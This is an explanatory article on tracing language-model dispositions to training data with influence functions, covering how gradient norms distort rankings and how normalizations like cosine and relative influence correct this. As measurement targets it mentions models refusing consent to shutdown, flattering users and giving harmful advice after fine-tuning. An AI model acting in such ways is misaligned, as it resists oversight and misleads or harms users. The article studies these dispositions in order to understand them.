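# Large-gradient documents and score normalization when tracing a model's dispositions to its training data

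## How a disposition gets one influence score per document

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to something a model does. This may be a single answer or a disposition, which is a tendency that appears over many prompts, such as refusing requests, flattering the user or giving harmful advice. To trace a disposition, researchers usually give every training document one number and sort the documents by it. They then read the top documents, or delete or rewrite them and retrain the model.

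A recurring problem with such lists is that a few documents with unusually large gradients can rank at the top whatever the disposition, because of how the scores are calculated. Several ways of rescaling the scores are meant to prevent this, and each reorders the list differently.

### Two gradients and a curvature matrix

A language model has a vector of parameters θ, often with billions of entries. Training adjusts θ to lower a loss, which for one document is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the document's tokens. The document gradient g is the vector of derivatives of that loss with respect to θ. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a training step on the document moves θ in the direction −g. The length of g, called the gradient norm ‖g‖, measures how steeply the loss changes.

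The score also depends on a number f(θ) that increases when the model shows more of the behavior. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) defines f as the log-probability of a chosen completion after a chosen prompt. In one example, the prompt asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the completion is a polite refusal.

Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, connect g to f. Give one document a little extra weight ε in the training objective and let the parameters settle at the new optimum. To first order they move by −H⁻¹g·ε, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The inverse lets the parameters travel far in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and holds them back where it curves sharply. By the chain rule, f then changes at the rate −∇fᵀH⁻¹g.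 Define the prompt gradient as q = −∇f, and the minus sign disappears:

score = qᵀH⁻¹g

A positive score means extra weight on the document raises f, so the document supports the behavior. A document with a negative score works against the behavior. With N training documents, adding one more copy of a document corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/N.

When f is a log-probability, q is the gradient of the loss on the completion, so the score is positive when lowering the loss on the document also lowers the loss on the completion.

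Sign conventions differ between papers and software packages, so it is important to check the sign before using their scores. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the leading minus and gives the summed loss on a test set as an example of the measured quantity. With that choice, a positive score means that the document makes the test answers less likely. An easy way to check the sign is to add the prompt and its completion to the training set as a document, with the loss counted only on the completion. Then g = q, and qᵀH⁻¹q is positive for any H with positive curvature in all directions. If the software returns a negative number, its sign is the reverse of the one above.

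For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has 49 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates H layer by layer in a factored form that takes little computation to invert. Grosse and colleagues used it to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached a unique optimum, which large models never do. Grosse and colleagues therefore substitute a related matrix that cannot have negative curvature, add a small damping term, and interpret the score as the response of a model that stays close to its final parameters. They leave open how well that response matches real training. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source attribution library of the same name, reports a test of this match. The team fine-tuned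 GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on varying data, and compared the predicted and actual effects on 50 test items. EK-FAC scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the actual effects. A method that differentiates through the whole training run reached 0.98 but needs far more computation. Rankings by qᵀH⁻¹g are therefore noisy even before large gradients distort them.

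### The plain inner product

Replacing H with the identity matrix leaves qᵀg, the plain inner product of the two gradients. Up to the learning rate, this is the first-order effect on the behavior of training on the document once. One step of stochastic gradient descent on that document, with learning rate η, changes the parameters by −ηg, so the behavior changes by about −η∇fᵀg = ηqᵀg. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing instruction-tuning data, starts from this interpretation.

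Kowal and colleagues describe the substitution as common practice with mixed results. It discards information about which directions are flat and which are steep, but makes the geometry easy to see.

### Turning a tendency into something differentiable

Refusal is a property of the text a model produces, but a gradient requires a smooth function of the model's parameters. One simple substitute is the log-probability of a phrase that stands for the behavior. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) measured refusal in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by the log-probability that the answer starts with "I can't". This takes little compute and needs no sampling, but it is crude because models refuse in many wordings. Habibi and colleagues report that the phrase had a low log-probability even on prompts that the model refused.

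Using a single prompt and completion has a related weakness, because the score also depends on incidental wording. In the study by Grosse and colleagues, the highest-scoring documents for the shutdown prompt on an 810-million-parameter model included a news passage about Israeli coalition politics. The passage had nothing to do with AI, but it contained the words "continue existing", which the completion also said in substance. At 52 billion parameters, the top documents were related in theme. Kowal and colleagues argue more generally that one output cannot capture sycophancy or refusal, since a sycophantic answer can take many forms.

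Using many prompts, each with its own target answer, makes the score depend less on any one of them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, the habit of declining questions that have no reliable answer. They collected 300 such questions, held out from training, and had another model write a one-sentence abstention for each, with a randomly chosen style instruction to vary the wording. Their f is the log-likelihood of these answers, averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the 300 questions. For safety refusal, they used 300 harmful prompts with refusals as the targets. Averaging over tokens keeps a long answer from outweighing a short one just because of its length, which can happen with the other common method, summing over tokens.

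Some dispositions have no natural target answer. Bad advice is easy to recognize and hard to specify beforehand, so researchers let the model answer freely and have a second model grade the answers. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, applied this to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. They took 44 questions, sampled 10 completions for each from the misaligned model, and had a judge model grade every completion from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). For each question they subtracted the mean grade and used the remainders as weights on the completions' gradients. Written so that f rises with misalignment, the measure for one question is

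f = Σₖ wₖ log p(yₖ | x),  with wₖ = (mean grade) − (grade of completion k)

Quirke and colleagues describe the general recipe, which is to sample several answers to a prompt that elicits the behavior, grade them, and differentiate a graded loss f borrowed from reinforcement learning. Suppose four answers receive grades of 9, 9, 8 and 2. The mean is 7, and subtracting each grade from it gives weights of −2, −2, −1 and +5. Raising f makes the bad answer more likely and the three good ones less likely. The grades enter the loss only as fixed numbers, so the judge need not be differentiable.

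Besides setting the sign, centering the grades makes the weights for a question add up to zero, so any component shared by the gradients of all the completions cancels out. Paulo and colleagues give writing in English and the ability to offer advice as examples of such shared features. Centering also means that a question contributes nothing if every completion gets the same grade, however bad the answers are.

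### One average prompt gradient

With M prompts there are M prompt gradients q₁ to q_M, and each document has M scores. The usual summary is their mean, the averaged score. Since the document gradient and the curvature matrix are the same in every term, they come out of the sum:

(1/M) Σⱼ qⱼᵀH⁻¹g = ((1/M) Σⱼ qⱼ)ᵀH⁻¹g = q̄ᵀH⁻¹g

The average of a document's scores over the prompts exactly equals its score against the average prompt gradient q̄, as long as each score is linear in its prompt gradient. Rescaling each prompt by its own factor before averaging breaks the equality.

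The identity reduces the computation to calculating H⁻¹q̄ once and taking one inner product with each document gradient. Luo and colleagues ranked a training set of 64,000 examples, which takes 64,000 inner products instead of the 19.2 million needed to score each example separately for 300 prompts. The Bergson library has a command that turns a set of prompts into one mean or summed gradient.

Averaging over prompts hides whether a document's influence is broad or limited to a few prompts. A document that scores 10 on one of ten prompts and 0 on the other nine has the same average as a document that scores 1 on all ten, though only the second looks like a cause of a general tendency. The two can't be told apart once the prompts' gradients have been merged, so a researcher who cares about the difference has to keep a separate score for each prompt, at least for the highest-scoring documents.

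Averaging also helps, but only on the prompt side of the formula. Each qⱼ contains a part that belongs to the disposition and a part that belongs to the question and its wording. The question-specific parts point in different directions and partly cancel, so q̄ represents the disposition better than any single qⱼ does.

### Length times alignment

For any two vectors the inner product is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. With H equal to the identity, the averaged score becomes

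q̄ᵀg = ‖q̄‖ × ‖g‖ × cos(q̄, g)

The first factor is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect their order. The cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the only factor that depends on both the document and the behavior. The middle factor, ‖g‖, depends only on the document, so it multiplies that document's score for every prompt and every behavior measured on the same model.

Take three invented documents and two dispositions, with ‖q̄‖ = 1 for both:

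| Document | ‖g‖ | Cosine, refusal | Score, refusal | Cosine, flattery | Score, flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dialogue with a refusal | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A dialogue with flattery | 3 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A garbled web page | 60 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.015 | 0.90 |

The web page ranks first in both lists although its gradient is almost perpendicular to both average prompt gradients. Its gradient norm is thirty times that of the refusal dialogue, so it needs only a thirtieth of the cosine to get the same score. If its cosines had been slightly negative, it would have ranked last in both lists and appeared to work against refusal and flattery more strongly than any other document. Documents like this, which may be called norm outliers, appear at either end of a ranking.

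Using more prompts helps only partly. If an outlier's scores change sign from one prompt to the next, averaging pulls them toward zero. But prompts that measure the same disposition also share other features, such as a chat format and a typical answer length, and an outlier that aligns with those features gets the same sign every time. When Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced factual answers to a corpus of 160 billion tokens in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, they found that documents with large gradients recurred among the top results for different queries, as did documents that mimicked the template of the questions. The centered grades of Paulo and colleagues can remove much of the overlap from shared prompt features from q̄, but they don't change ‖g‖.

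Restoring the curvature matrix does not remove the length either. If H has positive curvature in all directions, it has an inverse square root, and the score factors in the same way:

q̄ᵀH⁻¹g = ‖H^(−1/2)q̄‖ × ‖H^(−1/2)g‖ × cos(H^(−1/2)q̄, H^(−1/2)g)

The length of the document's gradient is now measured in rescaled coordinates, where flat directions count for more. This may change which documents have the longest gradients, but some gradients are still longer than others. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) describes the effect geometrically for ordinary classifiers. A training example that moves the parameters a long way is likely to have a large influence on a wide range of test inputs, while one that moves them a short way has a large influence only on test inputs whose gradients line up with the movement. In a two-dimensional illustration from the paper, a single outlier is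 the most influential example for every test point in a broad region of the plane. The paper's remedy, relative influence, divides the score by a measure of how far the example moves the model.

The factor ‖g‖ belongs in the formula because a document with a long gradient moves the parameters further in a training step. If the first-order estimate holds, deleting that document also changes refusal more than deleting one with the same cosine and a shorter gradient. Bergson's documentation page *Gradient Preprocessing* recommends the inner product where larger gradients indicate stronger relevance, and the cosine where norms differ for extraneous reasons such as sequence length. In the invented table, the garbled page has the largest predicted effect on refusal, but it has a comparable effect on flattery, and probably on much else, so it is a poor answer to the question of where the model learned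 to refuse.

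## Which documents have large gradients, and how to tell that they dominate a ranking

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) listed norm outliers as a known issue of gradient similarity. The evidence is uneven for the common description of these outliers as short, repetitive or full of rare tokens. Length matters, but whether short or long documents have larger gradients depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens. Repetition may well shrink a gradient, and rarity has less effect than you would expect from the loss on a rare token.

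### Length

An appendix to *LESS* sketches a simple model of how a document's gradient combines the gradients of its tokens. In this model, each token's gradient is the sum of a part that all tokens in the document share, for example because they have the same topic, and random noise that is independent between tokens. Let the shared part have length m, and let each token's noise have an expected squared length of σ².

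Suppose the loss is the sum over T tokens. The T shared parts point the same way, so they add up to a vector of length Tm, with squared length T²m². The noise vectors point in unrelated directions. When we square their sum, the products of different tokens' noise average to zero, and only the T squared lengths remain, for a total of Tσ². Averaging the loss instead of summing it divides the gradient by T and its squared length by T². The expected squared norm is therefore

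summed loss: T²m² + Tσ²

averaged loss: m² + σ²/T

With the invented values m = 1 and σ = 10, the norms (square roots of these expressions) are:

| Tokens in the document | Norm, summed loss | Norm, averaged loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 141 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 1,049 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 10,050 | 1.005 |

Lengthening a document from 10 tokens to 1,000 multiplies the summed norm by about 32 and divides the averaged norm by about 3, so summed losses favor long documents and averaged losses favor short ones. The bias is much stronger for sums because the summed norm grows without limit, while the averaged norm only falls from about 10 for a single token toward 1.

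With an averaged loss, a short document's gradient is large mostly because of noise that has not cancelled. This noise has no particular relation to the prompt gradient, so it raises the score about as often as it lowers it, and short documents collect at both ends of the ranking. With a summed loss, a long document's gradient is large mostly because it adds up many copies of the shared part. If the shared part aligns even slightly with the average prompt gradient, the score grows in proportion to the document's length and always in the same direction.

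Two groups have measured how gradient norm varies with length, both on instruction-tuning data, where each example has a prompt and a completion and the loss covers only the completion. *LESS* uses an averaged loss and plots gradient norm against completion length. The norm falls strongly with length across its datasets, and so does the size of the update the Adam optimizer would make. When the team selected data by plain inner product, the average length of the selected examples was between 11 and 20 for three target benchmarks, compared with 105 for a random selection. The method therefore ranks by cosine instead.

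Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, checked whether shorter examples continue to have larger gradients as training proceeds. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 instruction examples and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. At each checkpoint they correlated the gradient norms of held-out examples with the number of tokens the loss covered. The correlation was consistently negative on four datasets, so the bias toward short examples is not confined to one stage of training.

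LESS averages its loss over tokens, which tends to give short answers larger gradients, and it uses the cosine to keep them from dominating. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction, explaining that the cosine keeps long answers from dominating. For summed losses, only the derivation supports the prediction that long documents dominate.

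The model's weak point is its assumption that the noise is independent across tokens, which the LESS appendix itself describes as hard to believe because the tokens of a text are related in meaning. If the noise of any two tokens has a small positive correlation ρ, the averaged squared norm becomes m² + σ²(1 + (T − 1)ρ)/T. For large T, the last term approaches ρσ² instead of zero. With ρ = 0.01, a 1,000-token document has a norm of 1.45 instead of 1.05. The norm still falls with length, but more slowly.

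The loss used for scoring should match the loss used in training. Some training code averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so each document contributes its summed gradient divided by the batch's token count. Scoring such a run with a separate average for each document gives a 10-token document 100 times as much weight, relative to a 1,000-token document, as it had in training. If the code instead averages within each example first, short examples did have more weight per token, and a ranking that favors them is partly correct. Pretraining often avoids this problem by cutting text into sequences of equal length, so any remaining outliers must come from the content.

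### Repetition

Repetition would produce a large gradient if every copy of the repeated text had the same gradient. Suppose a text consists of the same 10-token phrase 100 times. Under that assumption, the noise in its 1,000 tokens would amount to only 10 independent draws, so it would stop cancelling after the first copy. With the values above, the averaged norm would be 3.3, the same as for a 10-token text, instead of the 1.05 of an ordinary 1,000-token text. The summed norm would be about 3,300 instead of 1,049.

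But the copies don't have the same gradient, because a language model soon recognizes the pattern and predicts the repeats. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give an identity that shows what follows. If the model assigns probability p to a token, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p/(1 − p))

The expression on the right is the negative log-odds. At the model's output scores, before it passes back through the network, its gradient has a length that stays within fixed bounds as p changes. The length of the loss gradient there therefore depends on p mainly through the factor (1 − p). For a token that the model predicts with probability 0.99, the loss gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient.

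Suppose the model gives each token of the first copy a probability of 0.1 and each token of the other 99 copies a probability of 0.99, and the log-odds gradients are the same in every copy. The first copy has a weight of 0.9, and the other 99 have a combined weight of 0.99. The summed gradient is only 2.1 times that of the first copy, so its norm is about 70, compared with 1,049 for an ordinary text of that length. The averaged gradient has a norm of 0.07. Under either loss, the repetitive text now has one of the smallest gradients in the collection.

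Which effect is larger depends on how fast the model learns the pattern within the text. A small model, or a text that repeats with irregular changes, could still produce a large norm. The whole argument is theoretical. Yu and colleagues studied redundancy in the sense of many differently worded documents stating the same fact, but they did not measure the gradients of texts that repeat themselves.

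### Rare tokens and high-loss text

The factor (1 − p) also limits the effect of unlikely tokens. When the probability of a token falls from 0.5 to one in a million, its loss rises from 0.7 to 13.8, but (1 − p) only doubles. A fall from 0.99 to 0.5 multiplies the factor by 50. A document therefore has a large gradient mainly when the model predicts few of its tokens with confidence, and a handful of very unlikely tokens adds little. The gradient with respect to the parameters also depends on how the error passes back through the layers, which this argument leaves out.

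Rare tokens can raise a document's score in two other ways. First, each row of the embedding table stores the vector for one vocabulary token and receives its input-side gradient only from texts that contain that token. Two documents that share a rare word can therefore match in a part of the gradient where most documents have almost nothing. Kim and colleagues removed the input and output token tables from their gradients to keep vocabulary overlap from driving similarity. Second, training data rarely produce gradients in the directions associated with rare content, so the loss is nearly flat there, and the inverse curvature matrix H⁻¹ magnifies whatever gradient the document has in those directions. Both effects are plausible, but the argument for each is again theoretical.

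In a study on tracing leaks of private information, Liu and Yang (2024) found that influence functions frequently traced a model's answers to training samples that contained tokens with large gradient norms, which hid the samples that mattered more. These tokens were mostly at the beginning of a text, where the model has little context and predicts poorly. The beginning makes up much of a short text, so these tokens add to the length effect under an averaged loss. When Liu and Yang retrained models with single tokens left out, the real effect of a large-norm token was sometimes small or zero, and the error of the influence estimate grew with the norm. This weakens the case for keeping the norm in the score, because the first-order estimate behind the score is least accurate for these tokens.

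Mislabelled examples have the longest record as outliers, though mostly outside language modeling. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), Hammoudeh and Lowd report that wrongly predicted or abnormal training examples commonly appear highly influential for every test example. They explain that, for squared error and binary cross-entropy, an example with a higher loss always has a larger gradient at the model's output. The relation is looser in a language model, because a document's loss is an average or sum over many tokens. A single wrong answer word in a long explanation hardly changes the gradient norm, but a wrong one-word answer may account for all of the loss. A garbled page has high loss on nearly every token, so its norm should be large for its length.

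Conversely, examples that the model predicts with confidence consistently look uninfluential, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call a low-loss penalty. The penalty is a particular problem for dispositions. Suppose a model learned to refuse from a few thousand similar refusals. By the end of training it predicts them well, so their gradients at the final parameters are small, even though they taught the behavior. Yu and colleagues give an example from fact tracing, where they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught each one. In one case, the gradient of the ordinary loss ranked the correct document 582nd out of 1,000, while the log-odds gradient, which drops the factor (1 − p), ranked it first. A ranking may therefore contain too many badly predicted documents and too few well-learned ones.

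### Why averaging over prompts keeps the outlier

A small invented example shows how an outlier gets through the averaging step. Let gradients have three components. The first stands for features that chat prompts share whatever they measure, such as format and language. The second stands for flattery, and the third for the topic of the prompt. Two prompts measure flattery, and their gradients are

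q₁ = (1, 2, 2) and q₂ = (1, 2, −2)

There are three training documents. Document A, (0.2, 1, 0), is flattering text. Document B, (6, 0.5, 0), is a norm outlier. Document C, (0, 0.3, 1), is about the topic of the first prompt and contains a little flattery. The norms of A and C are close to 1, and B's is about 6. With H equal to the identity matrix, the raw scores are:

| Document | Score on prompt 1 | Score on prompt 2 | Averaged score | Score on the control behavior |
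|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flattering text | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| B, outlier | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| C, text on the first prompt's topic | 2.6 | −1.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

On the first prompt alone, C scores higher than A because it matches the topic. Averaging the two prompts' gradients corrects this, because their topic components, 2 and −2, cancel. The average prompt gradient is (1, 2, 0), and C's averaged score drops to 0.6, well below A's.

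B's score does not change. Six of its seven points come from the first component, which is the same in both prompts, so no amount of averaging reduces it. With 300 prompts on 300 topics, the third component would still average out to about zero, and B would still score about 7.

The last column shows scores for a control behavior unrelated to flattery, whose mean prompt gradient is (1, −2, 0). The first component is the same as for flattery because the prompts have the same chat format. B again ranks first, with a score of 5, and both other documents score below zero, so B's lead for flattery is not evidence that it taught the model to flatter.

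### Does the score follow the norm, the length or the loss?

The quickest check on a ranking is the rank correlation between score and gradient norm over all documents. Rank correlation compares the order of two lists, so a few huge values can't distort it. The check uses the absolute value of the score because, with signed scores, outliers at the top and bottom of the list can offset each other and produce a correlation near zero even when large norms cause both. If the score includes the inverse curvature matrix H⁻¹, the relevant norm for a document with gradient g is the length of H^(−1/2)g, which is the square root of gᵀH⁻¹g.

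A positive correlation is expected, because the norm is a factor in the score. The logarithm of the absolute score is the sum of the logarithms of ‖q̄‖, ‖g‖ and the absolute cosine, and ‖q̄‖ is the same for every document. For random directions in a space with many dimensions, the natural logarithm of the absolute cosine has a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the logarithm of the norm has the same spread, so that norms typically differ from their middle value by a factor of three, then the norm and the cosine contribute equally to the ranking. With a wider spread, the norm contributes more.

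Shuffling the cosines can show how much gradient norms determine the top of the ranking, which is the part people read. After computing each document's cosine, you can reassign the cosines to documents at random, multiply them by the documents' norms, and rank again. You can then count how many of the original top 100 are still in the top 100, and repeat the shuffle a few times. If most remain, their norms would have put them there with almost any cosine. If very few remain, their original places depended mainly on alignment.

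Correlating the gradient norm with length and loss shows where the large norms come from. Length should be the number of tokens that the loss covers, as in the measurement by Nikdan and colleagues, not the length of the whole conversation. The norm should correlate negatively with length if the loss is averaged and positively if it is summed. The opposite sign suggests that the software is summing a loss the user thinks is averaged, or the reverse. With an averaged loss, one can also plot each document's squared norm against 1/T. According to the model above, the points should scatter around a straight line with intercept m² and slope σ². Documents far above the line have large gradients for some reason other than length, and they are the ones to read first. Among these, a high average loss per token identifies text that the model predicts badly, such as garbled pages and wrong labels, while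 the large gradients of the rest need another explanation.

### Do unrelated prompts produce the same top list?

If a ranking correlates with gradient norm, large-gradient documents may be dominating it. A more direct test is to rank the documents again for a few behaviors unrelated to the disposition, such as summarizing a recipe or converting units, using an average prompt gradient for each. If the same documents top these rankings and the original one, their large gradients are a likely reason. The test takes little compute once the document gradients are stored. Barshan and colleagues looked for this kind of repetition in image classifiers, and Chang and colleagues saw it when tracing facts.

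Two lists of the top k out of N documents share about k²/N documents by chance. That is 0.16 of a document for the top 100 out of 64,000, the size of the training set that Luo and colleagues ranked for abstention. An overlap of even five documents is far above chance, and an overlap of 50 means that half the list is not specific to the disposition.

Ranks are better than raw scores for comparing documents' influence across behaviors, because the scale of the scores can differ from one behavior to another. In a test of LESS on several capabilities at once, *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) found that the scale of influence values differed significantly between tasks, although each task had the same number of validation examples. A score that is extreme for flattery may be ordinary for recipe summaries, so a fixed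 cutoff would select very different numbers of documents for the two.

Some overlap comes from a shared answer format rather than from gradient norms. Kim and colleagues took five question-answering benchmarks and rewrote their questions in seven answer formats, including true/false, lettered options and JSON. They measured the cosine between the gradients of every pair of datasets, corrected for noise in the individual examples. The cosine was about 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same type of format, and about zero for the same benchmark in two different types of format. Cosine ignores length, so this similarity would remain after any correction for the norm.

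Some control prompts should therefore have the same format and typical answer length as the prompts for the disposition, and others should have a different format. If a document ranks high for the disposition but, among the controls, only for those in the same format, it probably matches the format. If it also ranks high for the controls in a different format, its large gradient norm is more likely the cause. For example, if the disposition is flattery in long conversational answers, the first kind of control could ask for conversational recipe advice, and the second could be multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers.

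A second check is to correlate the whole rankings for different prompts. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) provides a comparison for related prompts. It scored 5 million pretraining documents for many queries and correlated the scores between pairs of queries. When two queries required the same mathematical procedure, a document's influence on one tended to carry over to the other in three of four cases. We would hope to see correlation between two prompts for the same disposition. If prompts for unrelated behaviors correlate about as strongly, the correlation comes from something other than the disposition.

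Control prompts can also be part of the score. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models on data with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, and tested whether influence scores found those sentences. One of their scores is a document's influence on a correct sentence minus its influence on a nearly identical wrong one, which cancels the influence due to what the two sentences share. For a disposition, one can similarly subtract the score on control prompts, or on the same prompts with answers that lack the behavior.

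In the invented example, the difference between the flattery gradient and the control gradient is (0, 4, 0). The scores become 4 for A, 2 for B and 1.2 for C, so the flattering document, A, now ranks first. Subtraction removes only the component that the two sets of prompts share, and doesn't change the length of a document's gradient. If B's gradient were ten times as long, (60, 5, 0), B would score 20 and rank first again. Sindlinger and colleagues also scale the gradients to length one, to keep outliers with large gradients from dominating.

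### Do the same documents appear at both ends?

Outliers can appear at either end of a ranking, depending on the sign of the cosine. Suppose another control behavior has the mean gradient (−1, 0, 1). The scores are −0.2 for A, −6 for B and 1 for C. B, which ranked first for flattery and the earlier control, is now last. Comparing only the top lists would miss this and count B as a document that two behaviors share and a third does not.

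To run the check on a real corpus, one can rank the documents for about 20 unrelated behaviors and count how often each document lands in the top or bottom 1%. If a document's position had nothing to do with its gradient norm, this would happen for 2% of the behaviors on average, or 0.4 times out of 20. A document that lands there 15 times, sometimes at the top and sometimes at the bottom, almost certainly has an unusually large gradient norm.

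The behaviors compared in this check have to be unrelated. A refusal in the training data is correctly ranked high for refusing and low for complying. If the compliance measure is the refusal measure with its sign reversed, one ranking is the reverse of the other, and the check provides no information.

A score that changes sign between prompts for a single disposition is harder to interpret. Document C scores 2.6 on one flattery prompt and −1.4 on the other, though its gradient has an ordinary length, because the two prompts' gradients point in opposite directions on its topic. A short document with an averaged loss can show the same pattern because of noise. Checking the gradient norm distinguishes the two cases, as does reading the text, since a topical document will have an obvious connection to the prompt where it scores highest.

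## Relative influence: dividing by a document's effect on the whole model

A raw influence score estimates how much one extra copy of a document would change the behavior, regardless of what else that copy would change in the model.

Relative influence comes from the 2020 RelatIF paper by Barshan and colleagues. It ranks each training document by how much the loss on the prompt can change when that document is given more or less weight, with the change to the whole model limited to a fixed small amount. A document with a large effect on the whole model reaches this limit after a small change in weight, so it ranks first only if its gradient is well aligned with the prompt's.

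A document's relative influence depends on how you measure its effect on the whole model. Barshan and colleagues use two measures: the distance the parameters move (θ-relative influence) and the change in the model's losses (ℓ-relative influence).

### Limiting how far the parameters move

Changing a document's weight by ε moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹g and changes the behavior by ε × qᵀH⁻¹g, to first order. If the parameters may move at most a distance δ, then

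|ε| × ‖H⁻¹g‖ ≤ δ, so |ε| ≤ δ / ‖H⁻¹g‖

The change in the behavior grows in proportion to |ε|, so the best choice is the largest ε allowed. The behavior then changes by

δ × |qᵀH⁻¹g| / ‖H⁻¹g‖

Every document has the same δ, so it drops out of the ranking. The absolute value is there because the question allows the weight to go up or down, and a document that opposes the behavior can strengthen it by losing weight. The score itself keeps its sign:

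θ-relative influence = qᵀH⁻¹g / ‖H⁻¹g‖ = ‖q‖ × cos(q, H⁻¹g)

For a given prompt, ‖q‖ is the same for all documents, so the ranking follows the cosine between the prompt gradient and H⁻¹g, the direction of the parameter change the document causes. This is the ordinary cosine in parameter space, where steps of equal length count the same in every direction.

### Limiting how much the predictions change

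Distance in parameter space is a crude measure of how much a model has changed, because the model can move a long way in some directions without changing its predictions much. ℓ-relative influence limits the average squared change in loss on outputs z that the model would generate for the training inputs.

Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on such an output. The Fisher matrix F is the average of g_z g_zᵀ over these outputs. It approximates H when the loss is a negative log-probability and the model's predictions match the data well, so it can replace H in the influence formula. Changing the document's weight by ε then changes the loss on z by −ε × g_zᵀF⁻¹g. Squaring this and averaging over z gives

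ε² × gᵀF⁻¹ (average of g_z g_zᵀ) F⁻¹g = ε² × gᵀF⁻¹FF⁻¹g = ε² × gᵀF⁻¹g

If this may be at most δ², then |ε| can be at most δ / √(gᵀF⁻¹g). The same last step as before gives

ℓ-relative influence = qᵀF⁻¹g / √(gᵀF⁻¹g)

The quantity under the root is the document's self-influence, the score it would get if it were also the prompt. Barshan and colleagues show that this limit is equivalent to a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

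With H in place of F, the denominator is ‖H^(−1/2)g‖, which is the document's length factor in the raw score. Dividing by it leaves

‖H^(−1/2)q‖ × cos(H^(−1/2)q, H^(−1/2)g)

So ℓ-relative influence also ranks documents by a cosine, but only after multiplying both gradients by H^(−1/2).

Both denominators depend only on the document, so relative influence can be applied directly to a score averaged over prompts. Dividing each prompt's score before averaging gives the same result.

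### Where the two versions disagree

The example model has two parameters, with q = (1, 1) and H = diag(1, 0.01), so H⁻¹ = diag(1, 100). The loss curves normally along the first axis and is nearly flat along the second, which represents rare content. The last column of the table shows the result of scaling g to length one but leaving H⁻¹ in the formula.

| Document gradient | Raw influence | θ-relative | ℓ-relative | Raw influence with ‖g‖ = 1 |
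|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along the common axis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), along the rare axis | 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| (1, 0.01), mostly along the common axis | 2 | 1.41 | 1.99 | 2 |

For the rare-axis document, H⁻¹g is (0, 100). Its length is 100, so the θ-relative score is 100/100 = 1. The document's self-influence is also 100, and the ℓ-relative score divides by its square root, giving 100/10 = 10. More generally, if a document's gradient points along a direction where H has curvature λ, the raw score contains a factor 1/λ, the ℓ-relative score contains 1/√λ, and the θ-relative score contains neither. ℓ-relative influence therefore still favors rare directions, though less than raw influence does. This is because it limits the change in the model's predictions, which hardly change in a flat direction, so the parameters can move further there.

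The document with gradient (1, 0.01) ranks first by θ-relative influence, although its gradient is almost parallel to the first axis. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns the gradient into (1, 1), which has the same direction as q, so its cosine with q is 1. θ-relative influence is therefore not the cosine between the document's gradient and q unless H is a multiple of the identity matrix.

Scaling only g to length one keeps the full factor 1/λ. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) replaces each gradient in an influence formula with a unit vector, which gives this scaling when applied to influence functions. This step alone may not remove documents with unusual vocabulary or rare topics from the top of a ranking.

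Damping reduces the preference for rare directions. Barshan and colleagues added 0.1 to the diagonal of H for one of their image classifiers. In the example, that would change the curvatures to 1.1 and 0.11. The rare-axis document would then score only 3.2 times as high as the common-axis document by ℓ-relative influence, instead of 10 times, and 10 times as high by raw influence, instead of 100. The two relative scores returned visually similar images in Barshan and colleagues' comparison on handwritten digits, but that model had only about 8,000 parameters. Larger models can have a much wider range of curvatures, so the two scores could differ more.

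### The scores of documents A, B and C

In the flattery example H is the identity matrix, so both versions rank documents by the plain cosine between the gradients. The average prompt gradient is (1, 2, 0), and the documents' gradients are (0.2, 1, 0), (6, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.3, 1).

| Document | Raw score | Divided by ‖g‖ | Cosine | Divided by ‖g‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flattering text | 2.2 | 2.16 | 0.96 | 2.12 |
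| B, outlier | 7 | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| C, text on the first prompt's topic | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

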